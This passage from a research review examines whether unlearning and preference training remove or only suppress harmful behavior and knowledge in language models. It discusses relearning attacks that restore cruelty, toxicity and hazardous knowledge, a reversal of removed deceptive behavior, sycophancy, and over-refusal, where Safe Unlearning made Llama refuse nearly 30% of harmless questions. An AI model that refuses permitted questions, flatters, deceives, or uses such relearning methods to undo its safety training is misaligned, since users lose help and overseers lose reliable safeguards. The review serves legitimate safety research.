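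They trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, with about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Reward models trained on that project's data scored its replies. The scores have no natural unit, but lower harmfulness scores and higher helpfulness scores are better.

| Method | Human-labeled responses | Harmfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Alpaca | None | 1.36 | −11.86 |
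| Ascent | Bad | 1.21 | −12.01 |
| NPO-style loss | Bad | −0.91 | −13.49 |
| DPO | Good and bad | −1.02 | −13.39 |
| DPO, full dataset | Good and bad | −3.16 | −13.28 |
| DPO, generated good responses | Bad | −2.97 | −11.88 |
| D2O | Bad | −4.27 | −13.17 |

The NPO-style loss reduced harmfulness almost as much as DPO did on the same prompts, without using preferred responses. This is good evidence for Cheng's narrower proposal, at least where the preferred responses are noisy. Ascent barely helped, apparently because the run changed the model too little. The model's MMLU accuracy was 38.63%, against 38.61% for Alpaca, and its helpfulness hardly changed, which does not fit Duan and colleagues' explanation that ascent caused catastrophic damage. If so, the result is weak evidence about the much more aggressive runs in Yao and colleagues' work.

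Their own method, D2O (distributional dispreference optimization), puts the model's own responses where DPO has the preferred one:

$$L_{\text{D2O}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log r(y_i) - \alpha \log r(y_l)\Big)\right]$$

The model generated the responses $y_1, \dots, y_K$ for the same prompt, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push away from $y_l$. Duan and colleagues used $K = 11$. Averaging over the responses limits the damage if one of them is harmful, and training the model toward its own normal output helps keep it coherent. D2O even beat DPO on the full dataset, which had 23 times as many human labels.

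The generated responses still effectively serve as positive examples. Duan and colleagues obtained them with a variety of instructions, including moral ones. When they left out the instructions, harmfulness rose from −4.27 to 1.09, close to the original model's score. So D2O saves the cost of human-written good responses, but only for a model that can already write decent ones when told to. The computation needed to generate and process 11 responses for every prompt also offsets part of the saving. Duan and colleagues list this computation and the loss of helpfulness among the method's limitations.

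A further experiment on Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, used GPT-4o to select better generated responses as positive examples. Harmfulness barely changed, from −15.13 to −15.35, but helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78. One would expect this result if negative examples account for most of the improvement in safety.

### Which negative examples help

A harmful response can contain many harmless words, and ascent makes all of them less likely. Unlearning a bad example could therefore make a model worse. Feng and colleagues set out to measure this effect. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, treat unlearning as an optimization problem with two levels. The inner level unlearns one example $x$ with weight $\omega$, while a penalty keeps the parameters near their original values:

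$$\theta^*(\omega) = \arg\min_\theta \; \omega\, L_{\text{forget}}(x;\theta) + \lambda \|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

The outer level measures how this changes $J$, the average reward that a reward model gives the model's output. For a small weight and $\lambda = 1$, the change is approximately

$$\Delta J \approx -\frac{\omega}{2}\, \nabla J(\theta_0) \cdot \nabla L_{\text{forget}}(x;\theta_0)$$

Unlearning a bad response helps only if the parameter changes that make it less likely also raise the reward, which requires the two gradients to point in roughly opposite directions. This is not guaranteed for every response that people labeled bad.

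Unlearning one example has too small an effect to measure reliably, so Feng and colleagues tested unlearning on Llama 2 with 150 random groups of 32 examples. Unlearning improved alignment for some groups and worsened it for others. On SafeRLHF, a dataset of harmful and harmless answers, it improved alignment for most groups in which more than about 60% of tokens had below-average reward, and worsened it for most groups with fewer such tokens. This fits the idea that unlearning an example with mostly acceptable wording removes more good than bad.

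Their method, U2A (Unlearning to Align), chooses the examples and their weights together:

$$\max_{\omega} \; J(\theta^*(\omega)) - \beta \sum_i \sqrt{\omega_i}$$

The weights add up to 1, and here $\beta$ sets the strength of a penalty that favors using few examples. U2A first picks the examples with the largest estimated gain in reward. It unlearns them, re-estimates the gains from the changed model, adds more examples and adjusts the weights. An exact estimate would require a matrix of second derivatives far too large to compute for a language model, so Feng and colleagues replace it with a simple diagonal one. This approximation seems to work well enough, since on UltraFeedback, a dataset about general usefulness, unlearning the examples U2A chose for Llama 3 improved reward more than unlearning the same number of random ones.

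For the safety experiments, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on a mixture of good and bad responses, then tried to undo the effect of the bad ones. The table shows how often the models answered harmful requests and how long one pass through the training data took. PPO's time includes training the reward model.

| Method | Llama 2: answered | Llama 2: minutes | Llama 3: answered | Llama 3: minutes |
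|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.7% | – | 84.8% | – |
| Retrained without forget set | 60.2% | – | 74.0% | – |
| Ascent on all bad examples | 79.2% | – | 82.9% | – |
| Ascent with U2A | 11.2% | 27 | 16.2% | 18 |
| DPO | 0% | 17 | 0% | 18 |
| PPO | 0% | 172 | 3.1% | 186 |

U2A did much better than ascent that used all the bad examples. It also did much better than retraining without the forget set, so a retrained model can be a poor target when the aim is alignment. But DPO made both models safer than U2A did and took no longer. On Llama 2, the U2A model answered only 11.2% of the requests, but it used a standard refusal phrase in only about a quarter of its replies. At least 63% of its replies were therefore neither answers nor recognizable refusals, which is reminiscent of the blanks and nonsense in earlier ascent experiments.

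U2A did better on UltraFeedback. On Llama 3, gradient ascent with U2A reached an average reward of 1.11, compared with −0.28 for DPO and −1.30 for PPO. It also led on the larger Qwen2.5-14B but fell slightly behind both methods on Llama 2. This is nearly the reverse of what one would expect from the substitution argument, since learning from negative examples should be most competitive on safety and least competitive on usefulness. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 generalizes better and that UltraFeedback's negative examples are cleaner. Including 60% of the positive examples raised U2A's reward on Llama 3 to 2.35.

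### What preference training costs now

The figure of 2% compares unlearning with PPO, but developers now have many other ways to train on preferences. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) traces some of them to PPO's heavy use of compute and its sensitivity to settings. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, say there are so many alternatives, including DPO and KTO, that practitioners have little clear guidance on which to use. DPO can train on a fixed set of pairs, much like ordinary fine-tuning. Unlearning was attractive because it saved compute, largely by leaving out the reward model and reinforcement learning, which DPO also leaves out.

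Feng and colleagues are inconsistent about U2A's efficiency. In the main text they call it significantly more efficient than both DPO and PPO, but in the appendix they call its efficiency comparable to DPO's, which is closer to their measurements. On SafeRLHF, U2A used 4,069 training examples and DPO used 2,407 pairs. They estimate that DPO would have taken 29 minutes on Llama 2 and 31 on Llama 3 if it had trained on as many examples as U2A. By that measure U2A is slightly to moderately faster, though DPO got better safety results without the extra data.

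U2A also needs a reward model to choose its examples, and the reported times don't seem to include training one. On Llama 2, training the reward model took 74 of PPO's 172 minutes. A developer who had to train one first would need about 101 minutes for U2A, roughly six times as long as DPO. A developer who already has a suitable reward model avoids the extra time, but that model still depends on earlier judgments about which responses are good.

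Plain ascent and NPO don't need good replies to train on, so either may still be the cheapest option for a developer who has only harmful examples and no model that can write such replies. Far fewer developers are in that position than in 2023. For most others, generating refusals and running DPO costs about the same and also teaches the model what to say.

Unlearning can still save money after preference training. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) uses it to repair particular bad responses in a model that has already gone through RLHF. The method reduces how much the training examples behind those responses influence the reward model, then fine-tunes the language model while limiting changes to its other responses. This avoids the cost of repeating RLHF, but the developer still has to pay for the first round.

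## Why behavior is usually suppressed and not removed

Training a model away from harmful replies, by gradient ascent or DPO, usually stops it from giving them in normal use. But what produced the replies tends to stay in the parameters, as the toxic value vectors in GPT-2 did after DPO. Researchers can check for this with a series of tests, each more likely than the last to bring back the old output.

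| When the output has to stay absent | What its return indicates |
|---|---|
| On prompts from the forget set | The training did not work |
| On rephrased prompts and in other task formats | The change is tied to the wording or format used in training |
| After a few examples of the output in the prompt | The model can still produce it when the context calls for it |
| After brief further training on related examples | The parameters may still hold most of what the output needs |

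The relearning test, at the bottom of the table, is the harshest and the only one that gives direct evidence of whether behavior was removed. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats retraining as an upper bound on what prompting can recover, because retraining can change any weight in the model.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* divides success into behavioral suppression, representation-level attenuation and true forgetting, and ties each level to an attacker's access. Behavioral suppression holds against someone who can only send ordinary prompts. Attenuation makes an attack harder for someone who knows the model family and can gather a little data to retrain the model. Only true forgetting protects a model whose weights are public, and none of the method families in the survey achieves it.

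Ren and colleagues instead sort methods by their intended effect. Gradient ascent, NPO and the subtraction of fine-tuning changes are meant to remove, while refusal training, RMU and add-on modules that leave the original weights frozen are meant to suppress. Yoon and colleagues class ascent and NPO as suppression, but this conflicts less than it seems to, because Ren and colleagues also argue that ascent only suppresses in practice. They cite models that had unlearned TOFU's invented authors by ascent and gave wrong answers to the full questions, but could still answer correctly when given only part of a question.

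### Other wordings and formats

In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) measured how well unlearning carries over from one task format to another. They made two chat models unlearn facts about 200 famous people, then tested them with direct questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple-choice questions, and questions to answer letter by letter. The table shows how far the probability of the correct answer fell for Llama 3 8B, relative to the original model.

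| Method | Direct question | Blank | Multiple choice | Letter by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| DPO | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% |
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |

Refusal training and DPO used questions and answers as training data, and their effect nearly vanished on multiple-choice questions. Gradient ascent and NPO used running text. Their effect carried over well to fill-in-the-blank questions, but poorly to formats where the model had to output something other than the words in that text, such as the letter of an option.

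The multiple-choice results look somewhat worse than they are. With four options, a model that knew nothing would still give the right answer a probability of about 25%, so the largest reasonable drop is from the original 71% to 25%, a relative fall of about 65%. Refusal training achieved about 9% of that drop and gradient ascent about 31%.

Refusal training also cut the probability of the correct answer by 48% on direct questions from the retain set, not much less than on the forget set. The model had apparently learned to refuse a kind of question more than to forget a set of facts. This experiment concerns knowledge, but refusal training and DPO are also common ways to change behavior, so those changes may depend on format too.

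Ye and colleagues got better results by editing the model to turn its internal representation of one person into that of another, such as Stephen King into Donald Trump, but the multiple-choice probability still fell by only about 25%. The edit also requires a name to redirect, which a tendency such as flattery doesn't have.

### Knowledge and behavior under one protocol

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, ran the same tests on unlearning knowledge and unlearning behavior. The three knowledge sets covered hazardous biology, computer security and facts about ten famous people. The two behaviors were sycophancy and giving cruel answers about animals. They chose cruelty because it takes no special knowledge. The retain set contained a close counterpart to each unwanted reply, either a harmless rewrite of the cruel answer (with "torture" changed to "nurture", for example) or an impartial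 reply to the same prompt as the sycophantic one.

Sondej and colleagues compared their own method, RepSelect, with five older ones, including NPO, RMU and gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set. They tested the methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. All had to stay within the same limit on damage, a KL divergence of 0.01 from the original model on Wikipedia text. For each method, they searched 30 combinations of settings for those whose unlearning best withstood relearning. Their score is the average probability the model gives to each token of an unwanted answer that was not in the relearning data.

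| Llama 3.1 8B | Biology: before relearning | Biology: after | Animal abuse: before relearning | Animal abuse: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.160 | 0.168 | 0.156 | about 0.20 |
| NPO | 0.137 | 0.148 | 0.124 | near the original |
| RepSelect | 0.020 | 0.038 | 0.128 | 0.178 |

The figure of 0.20 is implied by the 13% reduction that Sondej and colleagues give for RepSelect on animal abuse.

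NPO and RMU barely lowered hazardous knowledge within the damage limit. RMU's score before relearning was 0.159, almost the same as the original model's. Even with thirty times the permitted divergence, none of the older methods scored below 0.11 after relearning. RepSelect reached 0.005 with the same divergence, but the model's MMLU accuracy dropped from 71% to 49%.

Before relearning, the older methods matched RepSelect on animal abuse. On Qwen, RMU did much better, cutting the score from 0.128 to 0.034, while RepSelect cut it to 0.090. Relearning then reversed nearly all of the older methods' gains, and RepSelect finished with the lowest score in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. Xu and colleagues make the same general point in their survey, that stronger suppression does not necessarily mean better removal.

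After relearning, RepSelect's improvement over the original model was 4 to 40 times that of the best older method, partly because the older methods had so little improvement left. These ratios don't show how much RepSelect's results varied by topic. On biology, its score after relearning was 77% below that of the original model after the same training, but on animal abuse it was only about 13% below. The retrained RepSelect model was more likely to give the cruel answers than the original model had been before any retraining.

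Sondej and colleagues reply that a reduction per token compounds over a whole answer. If each token's probability falls to 0.87 of its former value, a 50-token answer becomes about a thousand times less likely ($0.87^{50} \approx 0.001$). This calculation applies to one exact answer, and a paraphrase can gain the probability that the tested wording loses, as in the earlier ascent example.

Comparing 77% with 13% somewhat understates how well the behavior was unlearned. The biology answers are short and consist mostly of the hazardous fact, while a cruel answer contains many ordinary words that a model should still predict well. The score for a cruel answer therefore could not fall nearly as far, even if unlearning had worked perfectly.

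Examples in the prompt also brought the cruelty back in some models. After RMU, Llama's score was 0.004 with no examples and 0.178 with five, close to the original model's 0.200 with the same examples. But after ascent with retain training, Llama's score rose only to 0.020, nearly as low as RepSelect's 0.013, and Qwen's score after RMU stayed below 0.01.

These results come from separately tuned models. The Llama model unlearned with RepSelect scored 0.000 on animal abuse before the examples, compared with 0.128 in the relearning experiment, so the unlearning was apparently much more aggressive. The MMLU loss of at most half a percentage point was measured on the models tuned for the relearning experiment.

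RepSelect's version of Llama scored 0.001 on biology with five examples. Sondej and colleagues label this score multiple-choice accuracy. If the label is correct, a model that only lacked the knowledge should score about 0.25 by guessing, so this one had probably stopped answering in the required format.

### Where the edits land

Sondej and colleagues attribute the reversals to the directions in which older methods change the model. They recorded Llama's hidden states on hazardous biology text and found the directions in which those states varied most. The top 50 directions also accounted for 36% of the variance in harmless biology text. These directions corresponded to words such as "the", "virus" and "outbreaks", while low-variance directions responded to narrow details such as a particular virus strain.

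Next, they measured what share of each method's weight change, across all the directions they analyzed, lay along those top 50. The share was 33–41% for the older methods, 34% for a simulated relearning attack and about 6% for RepSelect. On this account, relearning easily undoes the older methods' edits because it changes the model along the same directions, but it mostly misses RepSelect's edits.

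RepSelect reduces the high-variance part of an update before applying it. For each MLP weight matrix, it adds up the gradients over the forget set and splits the result into directions $v_i$, each with a strength $\lambda_i$. It then shrinks the strongest $k$ directions in each input vector $a$:

$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)\langle a, v_i\rangle\, v_i$$

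Sondej and colleagues used $k = 512$, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest strength among those 512 directions. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest keeps a tenth of its component, and directions outside the 512 don't change. The method does the same on the output side of the matrix and then updates the weights once.

An attacker who knows how RepSelect works could retrain the model only along the low-variance directions. Sondej and colleagues tried this on biology, and it recovered less than ordinary relearning (0.027 versus 0.038).

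The evidence for this diagnosis comes from work on hazardous knowledge, so applying it to behavior requires some extrapolation. The one indirect check is an experiment in which Sondej and colleagues limited the animal-abuse edit to one band of directions at a time. The high-variance bands gave larger initial reductions on Qwen but were less robust to relearning. This fits the pattern of older methods doing well at first and then losing their gains.

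The variance figures are also ambiguous. The top ten directions' share of the variance is 4.3 times as large in hazardous text as in harmless text, while the ratio for the weakest group is only 1.4. By this measure, the high-variance directions are more specific to the forget set. RepSelect may therefore work largely because it does less damage and can make a bigger edit within the limit. A later variant that finds the directions from the retain set instead generally did even better, which fits this explanation.

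### What keeps the behavior in the model

One cause is that gradient ascent doesn't specify what should replace the unwanted output. There must be other causes, because behavior can also persist when the loss fully specifies the replacement.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model to act as if it had never learned a skill removes the skill. They trained small models from scratch, one on English and Korean and another, the oracle, only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's next-token probabilities on both languages until its probabilities nearly matched the oracle's. When they trained both models on Korean afterward, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it. They got the same result when the skills to unlearn were multiplication and division.

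A randomly initialized model trained to copy the oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The copies had almost the same outputs, so the difference in how fast they learned Korean must come from their starting parameters. This is the best evidence that no loss defined only on outputs can ensure removal. However, the experiment tested skills rather than dispositions, and the language models had only 100 million parameters.

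A model can also satisfy an unlearning loss by learning to recognize the prompts it is meant to forget. Ren and colleagues compared three similar groups of questions: ones the model had to forget, ones it had to keep answering, and ones it had never seen. After unlearning, the model's hidden states for the forgotten questions had moved away from those for both other groups, whereas erasing the answers should have made them resemble those for the unseen questions. Clearer separation tended to go with better unlearning scores. Adding a forgotten question to an ordinary one also made the model answer the ordinary one worse. The model seems to have treated the forgotten questions as a signal to answer badly.

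Recognition could also explain why training on harmless data can restore unlearned material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that sentence structure shared with the forget set contributes more to this recovery than a shared topic. If suppression depends on a certain sentence structure, ordinary training on sentences like that may undo the suppression. Behavior unlearning gives a model many cues to recognize, since harmful requests often have a distinctive tone as well as a distinctive topic.

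The retain loss also makes removal harder because it protects the words and facts that the behavior uses. Ascent makes a whole harmful answer less likely, but the retain loss makes the tokens that also occur in normal text likely again. In the animal-abuse data, the harmless rewrites shared most of their wording with the cruel originals. A developer wants the model to keep that wording, so unlearning can remove very little.

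Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, explain how sharing also makes an edit easier to reverse. In a linear layer, the gradient for a weight $W_{ij}$ is a product,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ij}} = g_i\, x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the activation of the weight's input and $g_i$ is the gradient at its output. If the retraining text never activates input $j$, then $x_j = 0$ and the weight doesn't move. An edit to weights that only the forget set uses can therefore survive retraining on ordinary text, while an edit to shared weights may not.

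Their own method sets weights to zero if they matter for the forget set and not for the retain set. They tested it on TOFU with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters, scoring how readily the model reproduced the forgotten answers. After retraining on the retain set alone, the score rose from 0.105 to 0.412 for RMU, but only from 0.099 to 0.133 for their method. However, their method reduced the model's general usefulness more. The argument is weaker when the retraining data includes the forget set, which activates those inputs again. That may be why Orgad and colleagues could prune the weights behind harmful answers and still largely restore them with a few harmful examples.

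Finally, small weight changes can stop an output. The cyber-defense survey cites an experiment on hazardous knowledge in which 0.9–2.4% of the weights accounted for the entire effect of unlearning. Pruning those weights raised accuracy on hazardous questions by at least 10 percentage points for every method tested.

Once a model stops producing an unwanted output, further training may not erase its remaining ability to produce it. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, tried many unlearning methods on small models and found that relearning usually reversed their effects immediately. They suggest that unlearning makes the relevant parts of the network dormant, and that training cannot erase these parts because gradients don't flow through them.

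RepSelect provides some support for this idea. Before calculating its update, the method trains a small temporary add-on that restores the unwanted output. Without the add-on, it lost 14–66% of its effect on the two behaviors and on facts about famous people, but none of its effect on the WMDP questions, which the models already answered readily. If safety training has already suppressed a disposition, developers may therefore need to reactivate it before they can remove it.

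Moving the weights further from their original values doesn't reliably make unlearning harder to reverse. Across the unlearned models that Chen and colleagues compared, this distance had a correlation of only −0.36 with how much relearning recovered. A measure of whether the change fell on weights specific to the forget set correlated more strongly, at −0.78.

Lee, Foote and colleagues instead damage the whole network and then repair it. They first suppress the unwanted skill, giving parameters $\theta_s$, and mix in random noise $N$:

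$$\theta_{\text{noisy}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_s + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how much of the suppressed model to replace, and $\beta$ sets the scale of the noise. The method then trains the noisy model to copy the outputs of the suppressed one. At its strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, with 60–80% as much computation. This shows that a skill can be almost removed, but doing so takes too much computation to be an easy fix for most developers.

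### Is knowledge any different?

All of this happens with knowledge too. Feng, Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which RMU lowered accuracy on hazardous biology from 64.4% to 29.9%, and training on five examples from the retain set brought it back to 62.4%. Most of the evidence for the causes above also comes from facts and skills, so behavior and knowledge differ at most in degree here.

There is still some reason to expect behavior to be harder to remove than knowledge. A fact often depends on a few distinctive words, such as the name of a virus strain, and an edit can target what is specific to those words. Cruelty and flattery use vocabulary and conversational skills that the model needs for everything else. RepSelect's reductions of 77% for knowledge and 13% for behavior fit this explanation, but they come from one method and one model, and the scoring favors short factual answers.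 With older methods, knowledge and behavior differ much less in how easily the unlearning can be undone.

Behavior unlearning can also be more durable than the animal-abuse results suggest. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) examines cases in which training a model to show one behavior also brings out another that it wasn't trained to show. Applying NPO to the second behavior beforehand completely prevented it in every case tested, while training still produced the first. Unlearning therefore kept the behavior from returning by accident, but this is an easier test than relearning because the later training contained no examples of the unlearned behavior.

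### What fast relearning can prove

Another objection concerns the relearning test itself. When knowledge or behavior returns quickly, this is evidence that the model retained it only if a model that never had it would learn it more slowly. Feng, Xu and colleagues showed that a model can learn new things from the test. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before the TOFU benchmark existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of the benchmark's invented authors. Its accuracy improved significantly on questions about other invented authors, whom it could not have known about. The questions evidently contained patterns that gave away some answers.

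Prompts can add information too. Feng, Xu and colleagues estimate that an optimized prompt of 100 tokens could encode about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to specify the correct answers that one such prompt had recovered from an unlearned model. The estimate shows only that the prompt could have held those answers. Its designers had optimized it on fewer than ten questions, so it is hard to see how it could have contained the answers to hundreds of others.

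A control model, where one exists, can show whether an unlearned model still retains knowledge. Chen and colleagues took a model that had never seen the forgotten TOFU authors and retrained it in the same way as the unlearned models. Its score for reproducing the answers rose by only 0.007, compared with 0.205 for NPO, 0.315 for ascent and 0.637 for RMU, so the unlearned models had clearly retained something. This result differs from the one for Phi-1.5, probably because a model can guess a multiple-choice answer from patterns in the options but can't guess the wording of an invented biography.

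Comparisons with retrained models do not always support the conclusion that unlearning only suppresses what a model learned. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with retrained ones after a short relearning test. Every unlearned model produced more of the forgotten class than the retrained model did for pictures of faces, but less for handwritten digits. Without the retrained models, some recovery in both cases could have looked like the same failure to unlearn.

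RepSelect's experiments lack this control. Sondej and colleagues retrained the original model for comparison. This shows whether unlearning had any lasting effect, but not how much of the unlearned model's cruelty after retraining was retained and how much was newly learned. The relearning data for animal abuse contained 371 cruel answers, and training on them ten times would probably teach any competent model some cruelty.

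The missing control matters more for behavior than for knowledge. Five biology examples can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of other biology questions, so if those answers return, the model must have kept most of them. But a few examples of flattery may well teach a model to flatter on every topic, because a disposition is supposed to generalize. Tang and Khanna reversed the removal of deceptive behavior with a few dozen examples, but the speed of the reversal alone could not show whether the model had kept the behavior or learned it again.

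The more convincing evidence that behavior is suppressed and not removed comes from interventions that don't teach the model anything. For example, amplifying seven neurons in GPT-2 after DPO brought back its toxicity. Relearning can't explain this result, though it comes from only one small model.

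## Whether unlearning harmful answers also removes harmful knowledge

A harmful answer usually contains facts, so training a model not to give such answers might also remove some of those facts. If it did, behavior unlearning would protect even against someone who gets around the model's refusals, because the model would no longer contain the information they wanted. The best evidence that this happens comes from experiments in which unlearning also affected harmful subjects outside the forget set.

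### The ripple effect

In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) randomly split 200 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful behavior, into equal training and test sets. For each training request, they generated a harmful answer with an uncensored version of Llama 3 and a refusal with GPT-4o. The retain set was 1,000 ordinary dialogues. Their method, Safe Unlearning, applies the NPO loss to the harmful answers and ordinary training to the refusals and dialogues. The training data contained no adversarial prompts.

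The table shows how often hand-written adversarial prompts drew a harmful answer to the 100 unseen requests, the perplexity of harmful answers to those requests, and the share of 250 harmless but alarming-sounding questions that each model refused. Circuit breaking is a method related to RMU that makes a model's hidden states on harmful text perpendicular to their original direction.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful | Perplexity | Harmless refused | Mistral 7B: harmful | Perplexity | Harmless refused |
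|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 67.8% | 1.71 | 4.0% | 74.2% | 1.84 | 2.8% |
| Refusals only | 54.3% | 1.74 | 4.4% | 27.3% | 1.96 | 5.6% |
| DPO, large $\beta$ | 24.1% | 2.2 | 8.8% | 7.7% | 39.9 | 17.6% |
| DPO, small $\beta$ | 0.2% | 855,000 | 35.6% | 0.4% | 16.7 million | 24.4% |
| RMU | 0.5% | 33,700 | 11.6% | 14.6% | 4,580 | 2.0% |
| Circuit breaking | 3.9% | 1.76 million | 5.2% | 7.4% | 21,500 | 10.0% |
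| Safe Unlearning | 0.8% | 589,000 | 29.6% | 1.7% | 763,000 | 7.2% |

The first row makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it is, because Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned that baseline on the harmless dialogues, which can weaken a model's safety training. The comparison with refusal training doesn't have this problem, and the gap is still very large. Safe Unlearning lowered each model's MMLU accuracy by less than one percentage point. The most effective automated attack still succeeded on 15% of the unseen requests with Llama and 26% with Mistral. Results for Qwen models of 3 to 32 billion parameters were similar.

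Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method has to generalize across. Refusal training teaches a model to recognize harmful requests, which an adversarial prompt can make look quite different. The harmful answer stays much the same however the request is worded, so training against it also covers wordings that nobody anticipated.

They attribute the effect on new subjects to three similarities among harmful answers. Answers about different crimes share steps, such as using a false ID, and phrasing, such as "Here are some steps". They also have similar internal representations. In the original Llama, the hidden states for harmful answers formed a cluster separate from those for harmless answers, even when the question was left out. A change that makes one harmful answer less likely should therefore make similar ones less likely too.

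The probabilities of individual words fit this account. In an answer to an unseen request about hiring a killer, the probability of the word "criminal" fell from 0.51 to 0.00004. The probability of the opening word "Here" fell from 0.23 to almost zero in an answer about sabotaging a laboratory, but only from 0.934 to 0.928 in one about business etiquette in Japan.

The method's failures are also partly consistent with the idea that unlearning removes harmful knowledge. The method did worse on open-ended requests, such as a persuasive article that minimizes a genocide. Two such articles can use entirely different arguments, whereas two sets of bomb-making instructions share many steps. On a broader set of 240 harmful questions, many failures involved bias, hate or harm that depends on context. One would expect these failures if unlearning removed particular facts and procedures, but also if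 the model had learned to avoid text that reads like criminal instructions, which are common in HarmBench.

### What improbable answers can show

Zhang and colleagues treat the rise in perplexity as a measure of how much harmful knowledge a model has unlearned. For an answer of $T$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

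This measures how readily the model would produce a certain text. The model could be less likely to produce that text because it lacks the knowledge, or because it has a strong tendency to write something else.

The size of the increase suggests that lost knowledge is not the main cause. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that guessed every token at random would have a perplexity of about 128,000. After Safe Unlearning, its perplexity was 589,000. A model that had never been trained on text about bombs would still know English grammar and predict most words of a bomb-making answer far better than chance. A few extreme answers may dominate the average, but more likely the model recognizes a harmful context and puts nearly all the probability on something else, such as a refusal. It could do this whether or not it still has the facts.

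A model can stop giving most harmful answers even though their text remains almost as predictable to it as before. DPO with a large $\beta$ cut Llama's rate of harmful answers from 67.8% to 24.1%, while the perplexity of those answers rose only from 1.71 to 2.2.

The results for DPO also make it hard to distinguish unlearning from alignment by whether knowledge is removed. With a small $\beta$, DPO had the lowest rates of harmful answers in the table on both models. Zhang and colleagues respond by counting DPO as an unlearning method when its settings make harmful answers improbable enough. But then aligning a model differs from unlearning its harmful knowledge only in degree, and the difference depends on a number the developer chooses.

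Part of the disagreement is over what "harmful knowledge" means. Zhang and colleagues define it as all the information needed to create a harmful response, and give a racist joke and the steps for making a bomb as examples. Under this definition, a model that can no longer produce a harmful answer has almost automatically lost harmful knowledge. That is adequate for defending a chatbot, but it doesn't show that the model has lost a procedure in the sense that knowledge unlearning requires.

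Over-refusal also points to a change in behavior. Safe Unlearning raised the share of harmless questions that Llama refused from 4.0% to 29.6%. Losing facts about violence wouldn't make a model refuse to explain how to kill a computer process. The refusals in the training data can't be the whole cause, since training on them alone raised the share only to 4.4%. The model seems to have become more sensitive to alarming words. The effect was much smaller on Mistral, where Safe Unlearning raised the share from 2.8% to 7.2%. Zhang and colleagues note that developers can reduce the problem by including harmless questions that contain such words in training.

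### Harmless questions about the same facts

One way to test whether a model has lost harmful knowledge or only the willingness to share it is to ask for the same facts in a harmless context. The model should answer correctly if it has only stopped giving harmful answers, but not if it has lost the facts.

Zhang and colleagues ran a version of this test to check for side effects, using 100 harmless questions that GPT-4o wrote about topics related to the unlearned answers. After Safe Unlearning, Llama gave detailed and useful answers to 97% of them and Mistral to 99%. For example, after unlearning an answer about contaminating a city's water, Llama could still explain how the water supply works. This is good for ordinary users, but it also counts against the idea that unlearning removed the underlying knowledge.

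This test isn't decisive because its questions were too broad. They covered general facts, such as that water reaches homes through pipes, which an attacker who wants to contaminate a reservoir would already know. A better test would use questions about the specific technical details in the harmful answer, in a context where someone legitimately needs them, such as treating a poisoning.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLLM*, offer an example closer to that. Their method finds the token that contributes most to a harmful answer, traces it to particular MLP layers, and changes the output weights of those layers by

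$$\Delta = E K^\top \left(K K^\top + \lambda K_c K_c^\top\right)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K$ are the layer's activations when the model is about to produce the harmful token, and those of $K_c$ are its activations on harmless text. $E$ is the difference between the desired output and the current one, and a larger $\lambda$ better preserves the layer's output on harmless text. The formula therefore changes how the layer responds in a harmful context and is meant to leave its other responses alone.

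In one example, the harmful answer recommended a surgical muscle relaxant for poisoning a dog. The edit made the model much less likely to name the drug when asked about poisoning, but the model still explained in detail what the drug is and how it causes paralysis.

Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the forgetting as irreversible. Their evidence is that adversarial prompts succeeded less often (for Llama 2, the success rate on one test set fell from 84.1% to 7.9%) and that the model gave harmful text an extremely low probability. Neither result shows whether the change can be reversed, and they did not test this by retraining the model. Safe Unlearning did slightly better on the same test set, at 6.9%, so tracing individual tokens had no clear advantage there.

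### When harmless answers disappear too

Other unlearned models do fail on harmless questions. Ko, Just and colleagues (*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, 2025) trained Mistral 7B to unlearn 50 harmful prompt-and-reply pairs about subjects such as drugs and weapons, until it gave no harmful replies to those prompts. They then created 161 harmless questions using keywords from the pairs. A language model graded the replies from 1 to 10, with 1 usually meaning gibberish or an incomplete answer.

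| Method | Harmless replies graded 1 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 53.5% |
| Yao and colleagues' three losses | 38.5% | 51.2% |
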